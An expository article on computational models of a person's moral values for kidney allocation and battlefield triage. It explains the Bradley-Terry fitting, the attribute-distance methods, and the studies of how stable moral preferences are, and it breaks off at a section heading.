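# Whose values should a machine act on when it decides in a person's place? Models of moral values in high-stakes allocation

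## What it means for a machine to decide in a person's place

A moral-value model is a computational model that predicts or reproduces the moral judgements of a given person or group in a given kind of decision. Much of the research on such models concerns allocation, which means deciding who receives something scarce. The usual settings are medical, such as choosing which patient gets a donated organ or which casualty a medic treats first. Related research tries to predict which treatment an unconscious patient would have chosen. A hospital or an army can use a moral-value model to inform a person who then decides, or it can let the model decide, in which case somebody gains or loses by a judgement that no human made at the time.

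A hospital might have one kidney, two compatible patients and no physician free to choose between them. A system built from the past judgements of one of its transplant physicians makes the choice instead. One patient is 30, has spent two years on dialysis and had five alcoholic drinks a day before the diagnosis. The other is 70, has spent six years on dialysis and had one drink a month. Neither has another major illness. In *Position*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a very similar case, in which a hospital requires a physician to let an AI make kidney allocation decisions on the physician's behalf.

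The physician here is the modelled person, whose judgements the model is meant to represent. The patients are the affected people, who gain or lose by the decision. The hospital learned the physician's values through elicitation, a series of questions in which the physician chose which of two fictional patients should have the kidney. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, put such questions to 289 online participants, who each judged all 28 pairings of eight patient profiles. The ages and drinking habits of the two patients above come from those profiles.

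A system that makes the decision itself is a delegate. It is also a moral proxy, an agent that decides for someone else and bears no moral responsibility of its own. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma applies the term "moral proxy" to machines that act without continuous human input but lack the kind of agency that would make them blameworthy. Thoma points out that it is often unclear whom such a machine is acting for.

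The case simplifies real practice in one respect. Where a national body ranks the patients, no single physician chooses between them, and the physician accepts or refuses the organ when it is offered.

### Delegates, advisers and rules

An adviser leaves the decision with a human. *Overcoming Chaos* (Shortridge, 2026) describes one example, a competition in which the US defence research agency DARPA is exploring how AI can assist first responders with triage, the sorting of casualties by priority. In the kidney case, an adviser would give its suggestion to a physician, who could reject it. With no physician free, nobody can reject it. An adviser can also become a delegate in practice, as it would if the hospital asked a busy nurse to confirm each choice within a minute and the nurse confirmed all of them.

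Fixed rules also allocate organs without anyone weighing up two patients, and did so long before moral-value models existed. SCOT's *Kidney Allocation Policy* (2024), the rulebook of the Saudi Center for Organ Transplantation, gives patients one point for each year since they began dialysis, up to four for a close tissue match with the donor, and five for being a child. It also gives them between 0 and 202.1 points for antibodies, with more points the more donors their antibodies rule out. If their tissue matches are equal and neither has antibodies that earn points, the 70-year-old leads the 30-year-old by six points to two.

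But those points only rank patients within the same class, and the classes depend on the quality of the kidney. For the best-graded kidneys, adults in the top 20% for expected survival after transplant come before other adults, which very probably puts the 30-year-old first. For the worst-graded kidneys, only adults over 65 are eligible, apart from emergencies. So under the same rules, an excellent kidney goes to the younger patient and a middling or poor one to the older.

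SCOT's scoring rule depends on values as well as evidence, since somebody had to decide that being a child is worth five years of waiting. Weimer (2025), in *Evidence and Values in Continuous Distribution Design*, finds the same mixture in American proposals for organ scoring. A rule like this differs from a moral-value model in what its weights are meant to represent. The weights in the physician's model estimate that physician's values, so they can be wrong about the physician even if every patient would be happy with them. SCOT's weights are not meant to describe how any particular doctor thinks, so they can be unwise or unfair but can't be wrong in that way. A published rule is also easy to check. For example, any reader with SCOT's table can see that its worked example gives 0.45 points to a patient whose antibodies rule out half of donors, when the table gives 0.48.

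A delegate can also act on values that come from its developer, or from no one in particular. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices of several large language models in kidney allocation scenarios with human preferences. The models' priorities among patient attributes differed starkly from people's. The models rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose a coin flip, whereas the human participants did. Newer models may well rank patients differently, but their priorities would still come from general training, so a hospital that installed one off the shelf could not say that the model was acting for the physician. Dickerson and colleagues found that a little further training on human choices often brought the models closer to people, which in effect turns a general system into a moral-value model.

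### Four parties to one kidney

Besides the modelled person and the affected people, the institution that deploys the system and the designer who builds it also have a stake in what it does. They may disagree about the two patients.

If the physician's past choices consistently favoured whoever had more years of life to gain, a model faithful to those choices would pick the 30-year-old. The hospital may hold that patients who have waited longest come first, perhaps because it has told them so, which would give the kidney to the 70-year-old. Both patients presumably want the kidney, but either could hold values that favour the other. The 70-year-old may believe that the young should go first, and the 30-year-old may believe that whoever has waited longest should.

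The designer's influence is less visible. The designer chooses which facts about a patient enter the model, and one who regards age as an illegitimate ground will leave it out. The model then omits the physician's main reason, so a model still presented as the physician's may give the kidney to the 70-year-old based on the remaining information about drinking habits. Reasonable people disagree about whether age should count. When Freedman and colleagues asked 100 participants to list what a kidney policy morally ought and ought not to take into account, age came up 80 times as something that ought to count and 10 times as something that ought not.

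Similar divisions appear among people who work with transplants. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys* (Larkin, 2022) reports an exercise in which 431 participants compared pairs of considerations for the American kidney system, rating the stronger of each pair on a scale up to nine. Medical urgency ranked highest overall and the donor's proximity lowest, but the weights varied between groups. One participant wrote that a patient who had once donated a kidney "wins every time". Others put patients who had run out of ways to receive dialysis ahead of everyone, and one wanted to know whether a patient's own behaviour had helped to cause the emergency. Transplant hospital professionals made up 65% of the participants, patients 10% and the general public and others 1%, so the unadjusted totals lean towards the professionals' view. Anyone who builds a model of "the community's" values from data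 like these favours some groups over others, even if unintentionally.

### Why anyone would hand over the choice

Freedman and colleagues give three reasons for leaving a moral decision to a computer. There may be no time to call a human, as when a self-driving car is about to crash. There may be too many small decisions to ask a human about each one, even though together they matter a great deal. Or the moral question may be inseparable from a computation that people can't do.

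In kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible living donors swap donors with each other. Finding the best set of swaps in a large pool is computationally very hard, so exchanges use software. Suppose a patient of blood type A has a type B donor, and two patients of type B each have a type A donor. The type A patient can swap with either of the others, but one of those two must go without. If the software only maximises the number of transplants, both swaps score equally and the internal details of the program determine the outcome, so a machine is already deciding who gets a kidney. Freedman and colleagues proposed that it should at least decide by values elicited from people, and that it should use those values only to break ties, never to save one favoured patient instead of two others.

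Lack of staff matters too. Under SCOT's policy, a transplant centre has one hour to respond to an offer, and no response counts as a refusal, so a patient can lose the organ because nobody at the hospital was available. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a 2026 news story from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), suggests that medics with more confidence in delegating could triage and treat larger groups faster, guided by an experienced medic's principles.

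A physician who allocates kidneys may be tired or stressed, so Keswani and colleagues imagine an AI that allocates them as the physician would when calm and rested. A model fitted to choices made at a desk might well stay closer to the physician's considered view than the physician does at four in the morning. The argument is plausible, but their paper presents it as a thought experiment and does not measure how tired physicians decide. Bias is harder to deal with. A model fitted to biased choices will reproduce the bias, and correcting it means building a model that no longer predicts what the physician does. Somebody must also decide which of the physician's tendencies are biases, since favouring the young, for example, might be a prejudice or a principle.

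Most of these reasons support using a machine but don't show that it should be modelled on a person. A points table is as quick as a moral-value model and doesn't tire either. Keswani and colleagues argue from trust that, when the stakes are high, some people, organisations or governments may let an AI stand in for them only if it reasons as its user does. The case for modelling a person is strongest where no agreed rule exists, and DARPA describes its interest as being in domains where experts disagree and the situation is ambiguous. By this standard, battlefield triage is a better candidate than kidney allocation, which already has detailed rules. But even those rules don't settle every case. SCOT sends exceptional cases to a sub-committee, and a moral-value model would be an alternative to that sub-committee's judgement more than to the points table.

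### What exists in late 2026

For triage, DARPA's In the Moment programme studies whether people will delegate to algorithms aligned with individual humans. Dstl used the programme's methods in October 2025 in trials with British participants and simulated casualties. CoVar (2026), an American defence contractor, announced in April that it had a DARPA contract to develop software that aligns AI with the characteristics of individual decision-makers. For patients who cannot speak for themselves, researchers have built prototypes that predict treatment preferences. Freedman and colleagues called their kidney work a proof of concept and tested it only in simulation.

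In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for allocating organs. Under OPTN (2024), lung candidates receive a composite score from 0 to 100, and ties go to whoever registered first. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, has since announced changes to the lung policy. Kidneys are still allocated by classes with hard boundaries between them. A proposal described in OPTN (2025) would replace these classes with a composite score like the one for lungs, but HRSA announced in *Modernization in Action* (2025) that it was pausing new policy work of this type. HRSA's *A Year in Review* confirms that the pause was to last until the network had dealt with organs being given to patients out of the prescribed order.

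*Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026) reports that 4,595 kidneys were allocated out of sequence in 2024, at least ten times the figure for 2020. People therefore still use discretion in a system that nominally runs on rules alone, and comparing a moral-value model only with the written policy would make the policy look better than it is in practice.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

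Suppose the system gives the kidney to the 30-year-old, and the family of the 70-year-old objects that the physician would never have chosen this way. Their complaint is about faithfulness, and evidence can at least partly settle it. One can ask the physician to choose between the same two patients and compare the answers, or check whether the model reached its choice through considerations the physician would recognise.

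The family might instead accept that the physician would have made the same decision, but ask why one physician's opinion about age should determine who gets the organ. A more accurate model would not answer this objection, because it is about authority. If the physician had no right to apply that opinion in person, copying it into software does not make it legitimate. Whether a person's values should guide the decision may depend on the case. A patient's own values clearly should guide decisions about that patient's treatment, but it is much less clear that a physician's values should guide a choice between two strangers.

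The family might instead accept the physician's authority but still want to know who agreed to let a machine exercise it, whether anyone told the patients, and who is responsible if the choice was wrong. The physician may have consented to a study but not to this use. A person is also not automatically responsible for a system's decisions because the system uses that person's values. Thoma describes designers who do their best to build a system around its users' values but give the users no control over it, and suggests that most of the responsibility may then still lie with the designers. In the kidney case, the physician could bear little or no responsibility even if the system decides exactly as the physician would.

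## How a model of someone's moral values is built

A system that chooses between two patients in a physician's place needs a procedure that extends the physician's answers about fictional patients to real ones. Researchers build this procedure in two main ways. In kidney allocation, they mostly fit scores to a person's choices between pairs of patients. In battlefield triage, they measure the person on a few named tendencies, such as how much a casualty's own blame matters to them, and then use a language model to find the option that suits someone with those tendencies. In both approaches, researchers make assumptions about the person before they collect any answers, and these assumptions can change which patient gets priority.

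### Learning from paired choices

The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that treats each choice between two patients as a match between two players. Every patient profile has a positive score w, and the chance that the person picks patient A over patient B is A's share of the two scores:

P(A over B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B)

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, A gets the kidney three times in four. The same is true if they score 300 and 100, because only the ratio matters.

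Freedman and colleagues explain the fitting with an imaginary survey of 100 people about three patients, a, b and c. In the survey, 63 people choose a over b, 72 choose a over c, and 58 choose b over c. Patient a therefore wins 135 comparisons, b wins 95 and c wins 70. Fitting the model means finding scores that make each patient's expected wins match these totals. With a's score fixed at 1.00, the best scores are 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c. The model then predicts that a beats b 64% of the time, a beats c 71% and b beats c 59%. Each prediction differs from the survey by about one percentage point, because two adjustable scores can't reproduce three percentages exactly.

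The scores measure how reliably one profile is chosen over another. A much higher score for one profile mostly reflects agreement between people in a large survey, and consistency when the choices come from a single physician. If the physician picks the younger patient every time, the simple version of the model has no best-fitting score, because raising the younger patient's score always improves the fit. Modellers usually deal with this by penalising extreme scores. As Freedman and colleagues point out, a score four times as high doesn't mean that saving the patient is four times as important, whether the scores come from a survey or a single physician.

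### The kidney-exchange study

Their study consisted of two online surveys run between autumn 2016 and summer 2017. The earlier figures on age come from the first, in which 100 participants each listed four characteristics to consider and four to ignore. After age, the most popular were health behaviours such as diet and drug use (53 mentions in favour, 5 against) and general health (44 in favour, 9 against). Having dependents came next with only 18 mentions in favour, followed by criminal record with 9, the patient's expected future with 8, contribution to society with 7 and attitude with 6. The researchers kept the top three and left out anything that the American allocation algorithm already used. The instructions had given age as an example, which probably inflated its count. People also list only what comes to mind, and the researchers accept that more participants might have endorsed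 criminal record if asked about it directly.

Each of the three features then had two possible values. Age and drinking had the same values as in the kidney case, and general health was either no other major problem or skin cancer in remission. The 289 participants in the second survey each made 28 choices between the resulting patient profiles, 8,092 in all. Half the participants saw the two patients in the opposite order on the screen.

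| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score fitted to each profile | Score built from feature weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, past cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | about 63% | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, heavy drinker, past cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.038 |
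| 70, light drinker, past cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70, heavy drinker, past cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The last column comes from the linear version of the model, which gives a weight to each feature instead of a separate score to each profile. (Freedman and colleagues appear to have printed these scores in the wrong rows, since the numbers fit a linear model only when matched to the profiles as above.) In the linear version, the logarithm of a patient's score is a sum:

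log w = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃

Each x is 1 if the patient has the feature and 0 if not, and each β is the weight of that feature. The weights, worked out from the published scores, are about −2.42 for being 70, −2.03 for heavy drinking and −1.23 for past cancer. In the kidney case, the 30-year-old drank heavily and is otherwise healthy, so the log score is −2.03. The 70-year-old drank little and is healthy, so the log score is −2.42. The gap is 0.39, so the chance that a respondent picks the younger patient is 1 / (1 + e^−0.39), or 60%. The separately fitted scores give the same chance, 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070), or 60%.

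The linear version is popular because it needs far less data. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 profiles and more than half a million pairs to compare, but only ten weights to estimate. But the modeller has to assume that a feature counts the same whatever else is true of the patient. The separately fitted scores allow a rough check on this. Heavy drinking cuts a healthy 30-year-old's score to 10% of what it would otherwise be, and a healthy 70-year-old's to 16%. The difference is small, and both versions rank all eight profiles in the same order. However, the scores come from pooled answers. Some respondents may excuse drinking in the young and others in the old, and these differences could cancel out, so the pooled answers would look linear even if few respondents reasoned that way.

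The list of features is a stronger assumption. The 30-year-old in the kidney case has spent two years on dialysis and the 70-year-old six, and many people would consider that difference decisive. Neither version of the model can take it into account, because no question mentioned time on dialysis. More answers to the same 28 questions would only make the model more confident in a choice that ignores it.

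### From scores to transplants

Freedman and colleagues ran the matching software twice so that the scores would only break ties. The first run treated all patients alike and found the largest number of people who could receive a kidney. The second run picked the solution with the highest total score among those that matched at least that many people.

In the small exchange from the previous section, a type A patient could swap donors with either of two type B patients. Suppose the type A patient is a healthy, light-drinking 30-year-old, and the type B patients are the two from the kidney case. The swap with the type B 30-year-old has a total score of 1.000 + 0.103, and the swap with the 70-year-old has 1.000 + 0.070, so the type B 30-year-old gets the kidney. The same would happen every time this tie arose, although the model predicts that 40% of people would have chosen the 70-year-old.

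Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties because nobody in the survey had compared different numbers of patients, such as two with one profile against three with another. If the software had maximised the total score, one healthy, light-drinking 30-year-old would have outweighed nine heavy drinkers of the same age, because nine scores of 0.103 add up to less than 1. Few respondents are likely to have meant that when they chose between two people.

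The researchers then simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times with the scores and 20 times without. Half of the proposed matches fell through, as many do in real exchanges when a surgeon refuses an organ or a late test shows that donor and patient are incompatible. Both versions of the software matched about 61.7% of the pairs who entered the pool. Pairs of every profile had roughly that chance of a match without the scores, but when the software used them, pairs whose patient was a healthy, light-drinking 30-year-old found a match nearly twice as often as pairs whose patient was a heavy-drinking 70-year-old with past cancer.

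Almost all of this change affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. A type O patient can only take a kidney from a type O donor, and only type AB patients can take a kidney from a type AB donor. Other pairs found matches at about the same high rate under both versions, so the public's views about age and drinking mattered mainly for patients whose own blood type, or their donor's, already made them hard to match.

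When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced values from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, the results barely changed. A simple ranking of the profiles would probably have worked as well for breaking ties. Small errors in the fit therefore probably matter little if they leave the order unchanged, but errors that swap two neighbouring profiles, such as the two in the kidney case, could still matter.

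Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange. A working version would need to cover more than two ages, give medical advice to the people making the judgements (about the outlook after skin cancer, for example), and give patients, donors and surgeons a say. It would also still assume that a person's preferences are stable, with one fixed set of scores behind all their answers, though people sometimes answer the same question differently on another day.

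### Measuring a person on named attributes

Paired profiles suit kidney allocation because the same few facts describe every patient, but triage scenarios vary much more. A medic may have to choose between two casualties, decide whether to leave one to look for others, or judge how much to trust an inexperienced assistant. Researchers in DARPA's In the Moment programme therefore describe the medic instead of the patients. They use decision-maker attributes, which are measurable tendencies in how someone decides.

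In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues model a medic's values with four attributes. Merit focus is how much the medic prioritises patients based on their moral responsibility for the situation. Affiliation focus is how much the medic favours patients close to the medic's own unit. The other two are how much the medic puts their own safety first under threat, and how much they search for more casualties instead of staying with the ones they have.

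A medic's attribute profile, like the physician's scores, comes from answers to test questions. For *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) gave participants psychological questionnaires and then short triage scenarios, each written to bring out one attribute. In one scenario the participant sees two casualties and picks one of five courses of action. The researchers estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 such questions per person in each scenario.

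Once the profile exists, a language model reads a new scenario and rates each option on each attribute. A distance formula then picks the option nearest to the profile. Take two casualties with equally serious injuries. Casualty A belongs to the medic's own unit and caused the explosion by handling a grenade carelessly. Casualty B belongs to another unit and got hurt while pulling people clear. On a scale from 0 to 1, the numbers might look like this:

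| | Merit focus | Affiliation focus |
|---|---|---|
| The medic's profile | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Treat casualty A first | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Treat casualty B first | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The distance from the profile to "treat A" is √((0.7 − 0.1)² + (0.4 − 0.9)²), which is 0.78. The distance to "treat B" is √((0.7 − 0.9)² + (0.4 − 0.2)²), which is 0.28, so the system treats B first. For another medic, whose profile is 0.3 for merit and 0.8 for affiliation, the same ratings give distances of 0.22 and 0.85, so the system treats A first.

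Under the kidney model's Bradley-Terry score, being younger always helps a patient, but under this formula a higher rating can count against an option. An option rated 1.0 for merit is as far from the first medic's 0.7 as one rated 0.4. The formula also gives each attribute equal weight, so a gap of 0.2 on merit counts as much as a gap of 0.2 on affiliation, even if the medic would weigh them differently.

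The calculation doesn't include the injuries. If A were bleeding to death and B had a broken finger, the system would still treat B first unless the list of attributes covered severity or the language model changed its ratings because of it. A usable system needs a good list of attributes and a way to tell when one of them is irrelevant. Kitware, a software company that built several of these systems, reports in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that its newer version also predicts which attributes are relevant to a given case.

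Medics with moderate profiles cause a different problem. A medic at 0.5 for merit and 0.55 for affiliation is equally far from both options, so the formula can't choose. Moderate scores can also be ambiguous, since 0.5 for merit could describe someone who always gives blame a little weight, or someone who ignores it in half of all cases and finds it decisive in the rest.

Cohn and colleagues try to keep that information by storing a spread of values instead of one number. They place a small smooth hump over each of a person's answers and add the humps together into a curve that shows how often the person leans each way. In one of their tests, single-number targets produced alignment scores of only about 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1, even for decisions the team had written to match the target perfectly. The curves separated good matches from bad ones much better, but they needed more data than about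 12 questions per attribute could provide. To solve this, the team later gave the questions to a larger group first, recorded how people at each level of an attribute tend to answer, and placed each new person by comparison with that group.

All of this assumes that the attributes are stable traits. Cohn and colleagues give the example of a medic who wants to save as many lives as possible and so starts with the casualties most likely to survive, then turns to the most critical ones once enough people are safe. They argue that the medic's behaviour has changed but the underlying value has not. That is a sensible reading of this case, but applied generally it makes the assumption hard to test, because almost any change in behaviour could be explained as the same trait in new circumstances.

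### From instructions to ratings

In the first language-model version of this approach, the model made the decision. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, gave the model a definition of an attribute and told it to choose as someone high or low on that attribute would. They tested this on a dataset they created, Medical Triage Alignment, which has 62 scenarios covering six attributes: protocol focus (keeping to the rules), fairness, risk aversion, continuing care (staying with current patients), moral desert and utilitarianism. Later work on triage has followed a similar pattern. *DecisionFlow* (2025), for example, also sets six attributes to high or low.

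In one scenario, a rural ambulance crew has just loaded a patient with gunshot wounds when police report that he is an armed robber. The clerk he shot is inside the shop in equally serious condition, and the ambulance has room for only one of them. Taking the robber counts as high continuing care, and unloading him to take the clerk counts as low. Many readers would say the case is about what the robber deserves, but the scenarios test one attribute at a time, so they can't show how someone who cares about both continuing care and what patients deserve would decide.

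Hu and colleagues also corrected for a model's own leanings by sampling five answers under the target instruction and five under its opposite, then subtracting the second set of votes from the first. If the target is high continuing care, the model might choose the robber twice and the clerk three times. Under the opposite instruction, it might choose the clerk all five times. The robber then scores 2 − 0 = 2 and the clerk 3 − 5 = −2, so the system chooses the robber. The clerk won the first vote only because the model tends to favour the clerk whatever its instructions.

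Without any instruction, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, the best model tested, made the right choice 49% of the time for high targets and 51% for low ones. The instruction alone raised these figures to 80% and 76%, and subtracting the opposite votes raised them further to 83% and 86%. Sampling more answers without the subtraction made little difference. These methods had little effect on Falcon 7B, a smaller model, which finished at 47% and 49%.

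"Right" here means that the model picked the option that the scenario's writer had labelled as high or low, with the label checked by at least one colleague. The options were written to make the labels obvious. The results show that a language model can tell what a fair or cautious medic would do in a clear case, but the test didn't use any real medics' choices. Protocol focus had only three scenarios, so one scenario could change its score a lot.

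*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents open-source software for comparing methods like this one side by side. The user can swap the language model, the method or the target attribute and see how the system's choice changes. In the paper's example, a car has injured a thief and a person who was trying to stop the thief. With no target attribute, the system chooses to treat the thief first because the thief's injuries are worse. With high moral desert as the target, it chooses to treat the other person first, on the ground that this person has more "moral merit".

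They also tested newer models on the triage dataset. Models without a target scored around 50%, which is almost guaranteed because a model that gives the same answer for both targets will be right for one of them. Instructions raised the average to between 66% and 75%. Size made surprisingly little difference, with a 7-billion-parameter model scoring 75% and a 70-billion-parameter model scoring 74%. Kaleido, a specialised model that judges whether an action supports or opposes a given value, did best at 81% to 83%, depending on its size. But both sizes of Kaleido scored only 50% on fairness, no better than chance, so a good average can hide complete failure on a value people care about.

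More capable models may need less help. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) found that plain-language instructions shifted such models' emergency triage decisions towards a stated view of how much worse it is to underestimate an emergency than to overestimate one. But someone has to put that view into words, and medics may not know how to do that for their own values. This is a good reason to infer their values from their choices.

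In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the language model only to rate the options, and a distance formula like the one in the grenade example to choose between them. In their method, few-shot comparative regression, the model is given five similar scenarios with the correct ratings, then rates all the options in the new scenario together, writing a reason before each rating. Separating rating from choosing helps because language models tend to favour options that look morally good, even when the target calls for something else. Models that chose directly did poorly on targets low on every value, whereas the method that only asked for ratings did about equally well on high and low targets. The same ratings can also be reused for any number of people with different profiles.

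Adams and colleagues found modest gains when they tested the method on chatbot replies instead of triage, using two datasets where random choice would be right about half the time. On moral questions, the method chose correctly in 58% to 59% of cases, compared with about 55% for instructions alone. On general preferences about replies, such as their length or complexity, it reached 59% with a small model and 68% with a large one. These tests used several attributes at once, which is harder than the single-attribute scenarios in the triage dataset and closer to what a real person's profile would require.

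*Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, by Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, describes a version for triage. In one scenario, a medic must choose between treating a wounded soldier from the medic's own unit and treating a wounded enemy. The rules of engagement require the medic to treat American and non-American casualties alike. The target for favouring one's own side is 90 out of 100. The language model rates treating the soldier at 100 and treating the enemy at 0, and the system chooses to treat the soldier. The rules don't affect this choice because the formula compares only the ratings and the target.

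On average, this version improved the alignment score by 31% over a language model with no target. The score is 1 minus the gap between the target and the average rating of the system's choices, so it measures overall tendency rather than individual decisions. For example, with a target of 50 and options rated 100 and 0, a system gets a perfect score if it favours its own side in any five cases out of ten. It could therefore score perfectly while disagreeing with the medic in all ten cases, if the medic favoured that side only in the other five.

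Most of these targets are also invented. McVay and colleagues instead used real participants' profiles on all four attributes. Across different language models, their aligned systems matched those profiles significantly better than systems without a target. This shows that the method can work with the mixed profiles of real people. However, the test only measures agreement with a profile, and how well that profile represents a person's values depends on the questions used to build it.

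### Reasoning from past cases

Another way to find the option nearest to a profile is to look at what people with known profiles did before. *Algorithmic Decision-Making in Difficult Scenarios* (Rauch, Addison and colleagues) describes a triage system that does this, and *Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage* (Molineaux, Weber and colleagues) develops it further. The system keeps a library of past cases, each with the situation, the decision, an analysis of the decision and the decision-maker's attribute level. The analysis draws on simulations of how the patients might fare, simple rules of thumb and estimates of facts that the medic can't observe.

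When a new case arrives, the system lists the possible decisions and analyses each in the same way. For each decision, it finds the most similar past cases and averages the attribute levels of the people they came from, giving more similar cases more weight. It then picks the decision whose average is nearest to the target. For example, the target for merit might be 0.7, and the three cases most similar to "treat B" might come from people with merit levels of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give an average of 0.71. If the cases most similar to "treat A" average 0.21, the system picks "treat B".

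This approach doesn't require anyone to define merit in words, and it can represent a person at 0.5 as easily as a person at 1. It assumes that similar decisions in similar situations come from similar people, and how the system measures similarity depends on which facts its designers chose to record. It can't account for a fact missing from the library, just as the kidney survey didn't capture waiting time.

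*Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) compares a rebuilt version of the case-based system with Hu and colleagues' method, now running on GPT-4 and GPT-5. The task was to choose one of four health insurance plans for three fictional people. Alex avoids all risk, Chad welcomes it, and Brie is in the middle. The case-based system learned from 5,000 examples, while the language models received only descriptions. On 1,000 test questions, the case-based system and GPT-4 both scored 89.2% overall, and GPT-5 scored 89.5%.

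The language models were nearly perfect for Alex and Chad but clearly worse for Brie, whose risk tolerance is moderate. The case-based system did better than the language models for Brie. Mainali and colleagues suggest that moderate risk tolerance is hard to describe without using words that describe the extremes. That would be a serious limitation, since most people are probably more like Brie. The test can't show how well either system would choose for an actual person, because the correct answers for all three customers were based on a neural network's estimates of how much risk tolerance each plan implied.

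## Does the model choose as the person would?

Fidelity of choice is how often a moral-value model picks what the person it models would pick. Researchers usually measure it by fitting the model to most of a person's answers and counting how many of the rest it predicts correctly. For the physician in the kidney case, they might fit the model to 40 answers and test it on another 20.

The model's score depends on what counts as the right answer. This could be the physician's answer on one day, the answer the physician gives most often when asked repeatedly, or the choice the physician would make with a real kidney and two real patients. Most studies use the first because it takes only one survey. Studies of language models often use a group's majority answer instead, which may not match any individual in the group.

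### How often people agree with themselves

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people answer the same kidney question the same way on different days. They recruited 30 people online for one study and 82 for another, and offered each person up to ten sessions of 60 questions over two weeks. Most questions paired patients with random characteristics, but six questions appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers shuffled the layout to make the repeats harder to notice. Many participants missed sessions, so the results cover only those who answered at least 300 questions, 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

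Response stability is how often a person gives their own most frequent answer when the same question is repeated. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten is 80% stable. In the second study, almost everyone agreed on the answer to three of the repeated questions, and average stability on these was at least 99%. Participants were divided on the other three, and average stability was between 86% and 88%.

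In one of the divisive questions, participants chose between two patients. The first had waited five years, would gain ten years of life, supported an elderly relative, could work 20 hours a week after the transplant and was underweight. The second had waited three years, would gain 20 years of life, supported nobody, could work 40 hours a week and was obese. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time, and on average each participant gave their own usual answer 86% of the time.

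Only one question in the first study really divided people, and answers to it were 90% stable. The paper's abstract says answers to controversial questions changed about 10% to 18% of the time, but the paper's figures for individual questions only range from 10% to 14%. Consistency also varied a lot from person to person. On the divisive questions, some participants always gave the same answer and others split theirs evenly. Only five of the 52 people in the second study were perfectly consistent on all six questions.

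Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why participants' answers varied. In the second study, they had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual one. On the question above, they averaged 13.7 seconds for those answers and 9.1 seconds for their usual answer. Their answers varied most when a model of their own values gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that they wavered because the decision was close.

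*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by some of the same researchers, found a similar level of inconsistency. It analysed answers from 404 people who had completed three to five sessions, with eight facts given about each patient. Participants changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

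Boerstler and colleagues also asked whether people's overall way of deciding changed. They fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs. Some disagreement is inevitable with only 60 answers per session, so the researchers repeated the analysis with an invented participant who always followed a fixed rule. Those models agreed on 88% to 89% of pairs.

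The researchers took the gap as evidence that real participants changed how they made decisions from one session to the next. They may be right, but the invented participant always answered close calls consistently. Someone with fixed values who answered close calls differently from day to day would also produce a gap, so this test can't distinguish a change of values from ordinary inconsistency.

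Models of two different people agreed on 73% to 75% of pairs, only about six percentage points less than two models of the same person. A like-for-like comparison would probably show a wider gap, because the researchers fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, which makes those models less noisy than models of a single session.

### The ceiling on a model's score

If the physician gives their usual answer to a contested question 86% of the time, a model that always predicts that answer will agree with them 86% of the time. No model that knows only the question can do better.

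The physician's own answers from another day would do worse. Two sittings agree when the physician gives the usual answer both times or the unusual answer both times. If the sittings are independent, the chance of this is:

0.86² + 0.14² = 0.74 + 0.02 = 0.76

A model that scores 80% on such questions therefore predicts the physician's answers better than the physician's previous answers do. At least 14 of the 20 points it misses come from the physician's own inconsistency rather than from flaws in the model.

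The 76% figure is for one person. In a group with the same average stability, two sittings agree more often if some people are more stable than others. For example, if half the group is 100% stable and the other half 72%, average stability is still 86%, but two sittings agree 80% of the time. Participants in Boerstler and colleagues' second study varied by about this much on the divisive questions. Measured stability tends to be slightly too high for the least stable people. Someone who tossed a coin every time would favour one patient a little by luck, and would score 59% on average over 20 repeats instead of 50%.

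A model can also score well by being more consistent than the physician. A second model that copied the physician's wavering would choose the physician's usual answer 86% of the time and the other answer 14% of the time. Over many similar cases, it would give each kind of patient the same share of kidneys as the physician would. But it would agree with the physician on only 76% of individual answers, ten percentage points less than the model that always chooses the usual answer.

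Which of these models is better depends on why the physician wavers. If the physician is tired or distracted, they would probably prefer the consistent model. But if the physician wavers because both patients have a strong claim, the consistent model turns a slight preference into a fixed rule, and patients of the less favoured kind never get the kidney in that situation.

### Why errors gather in contested cases

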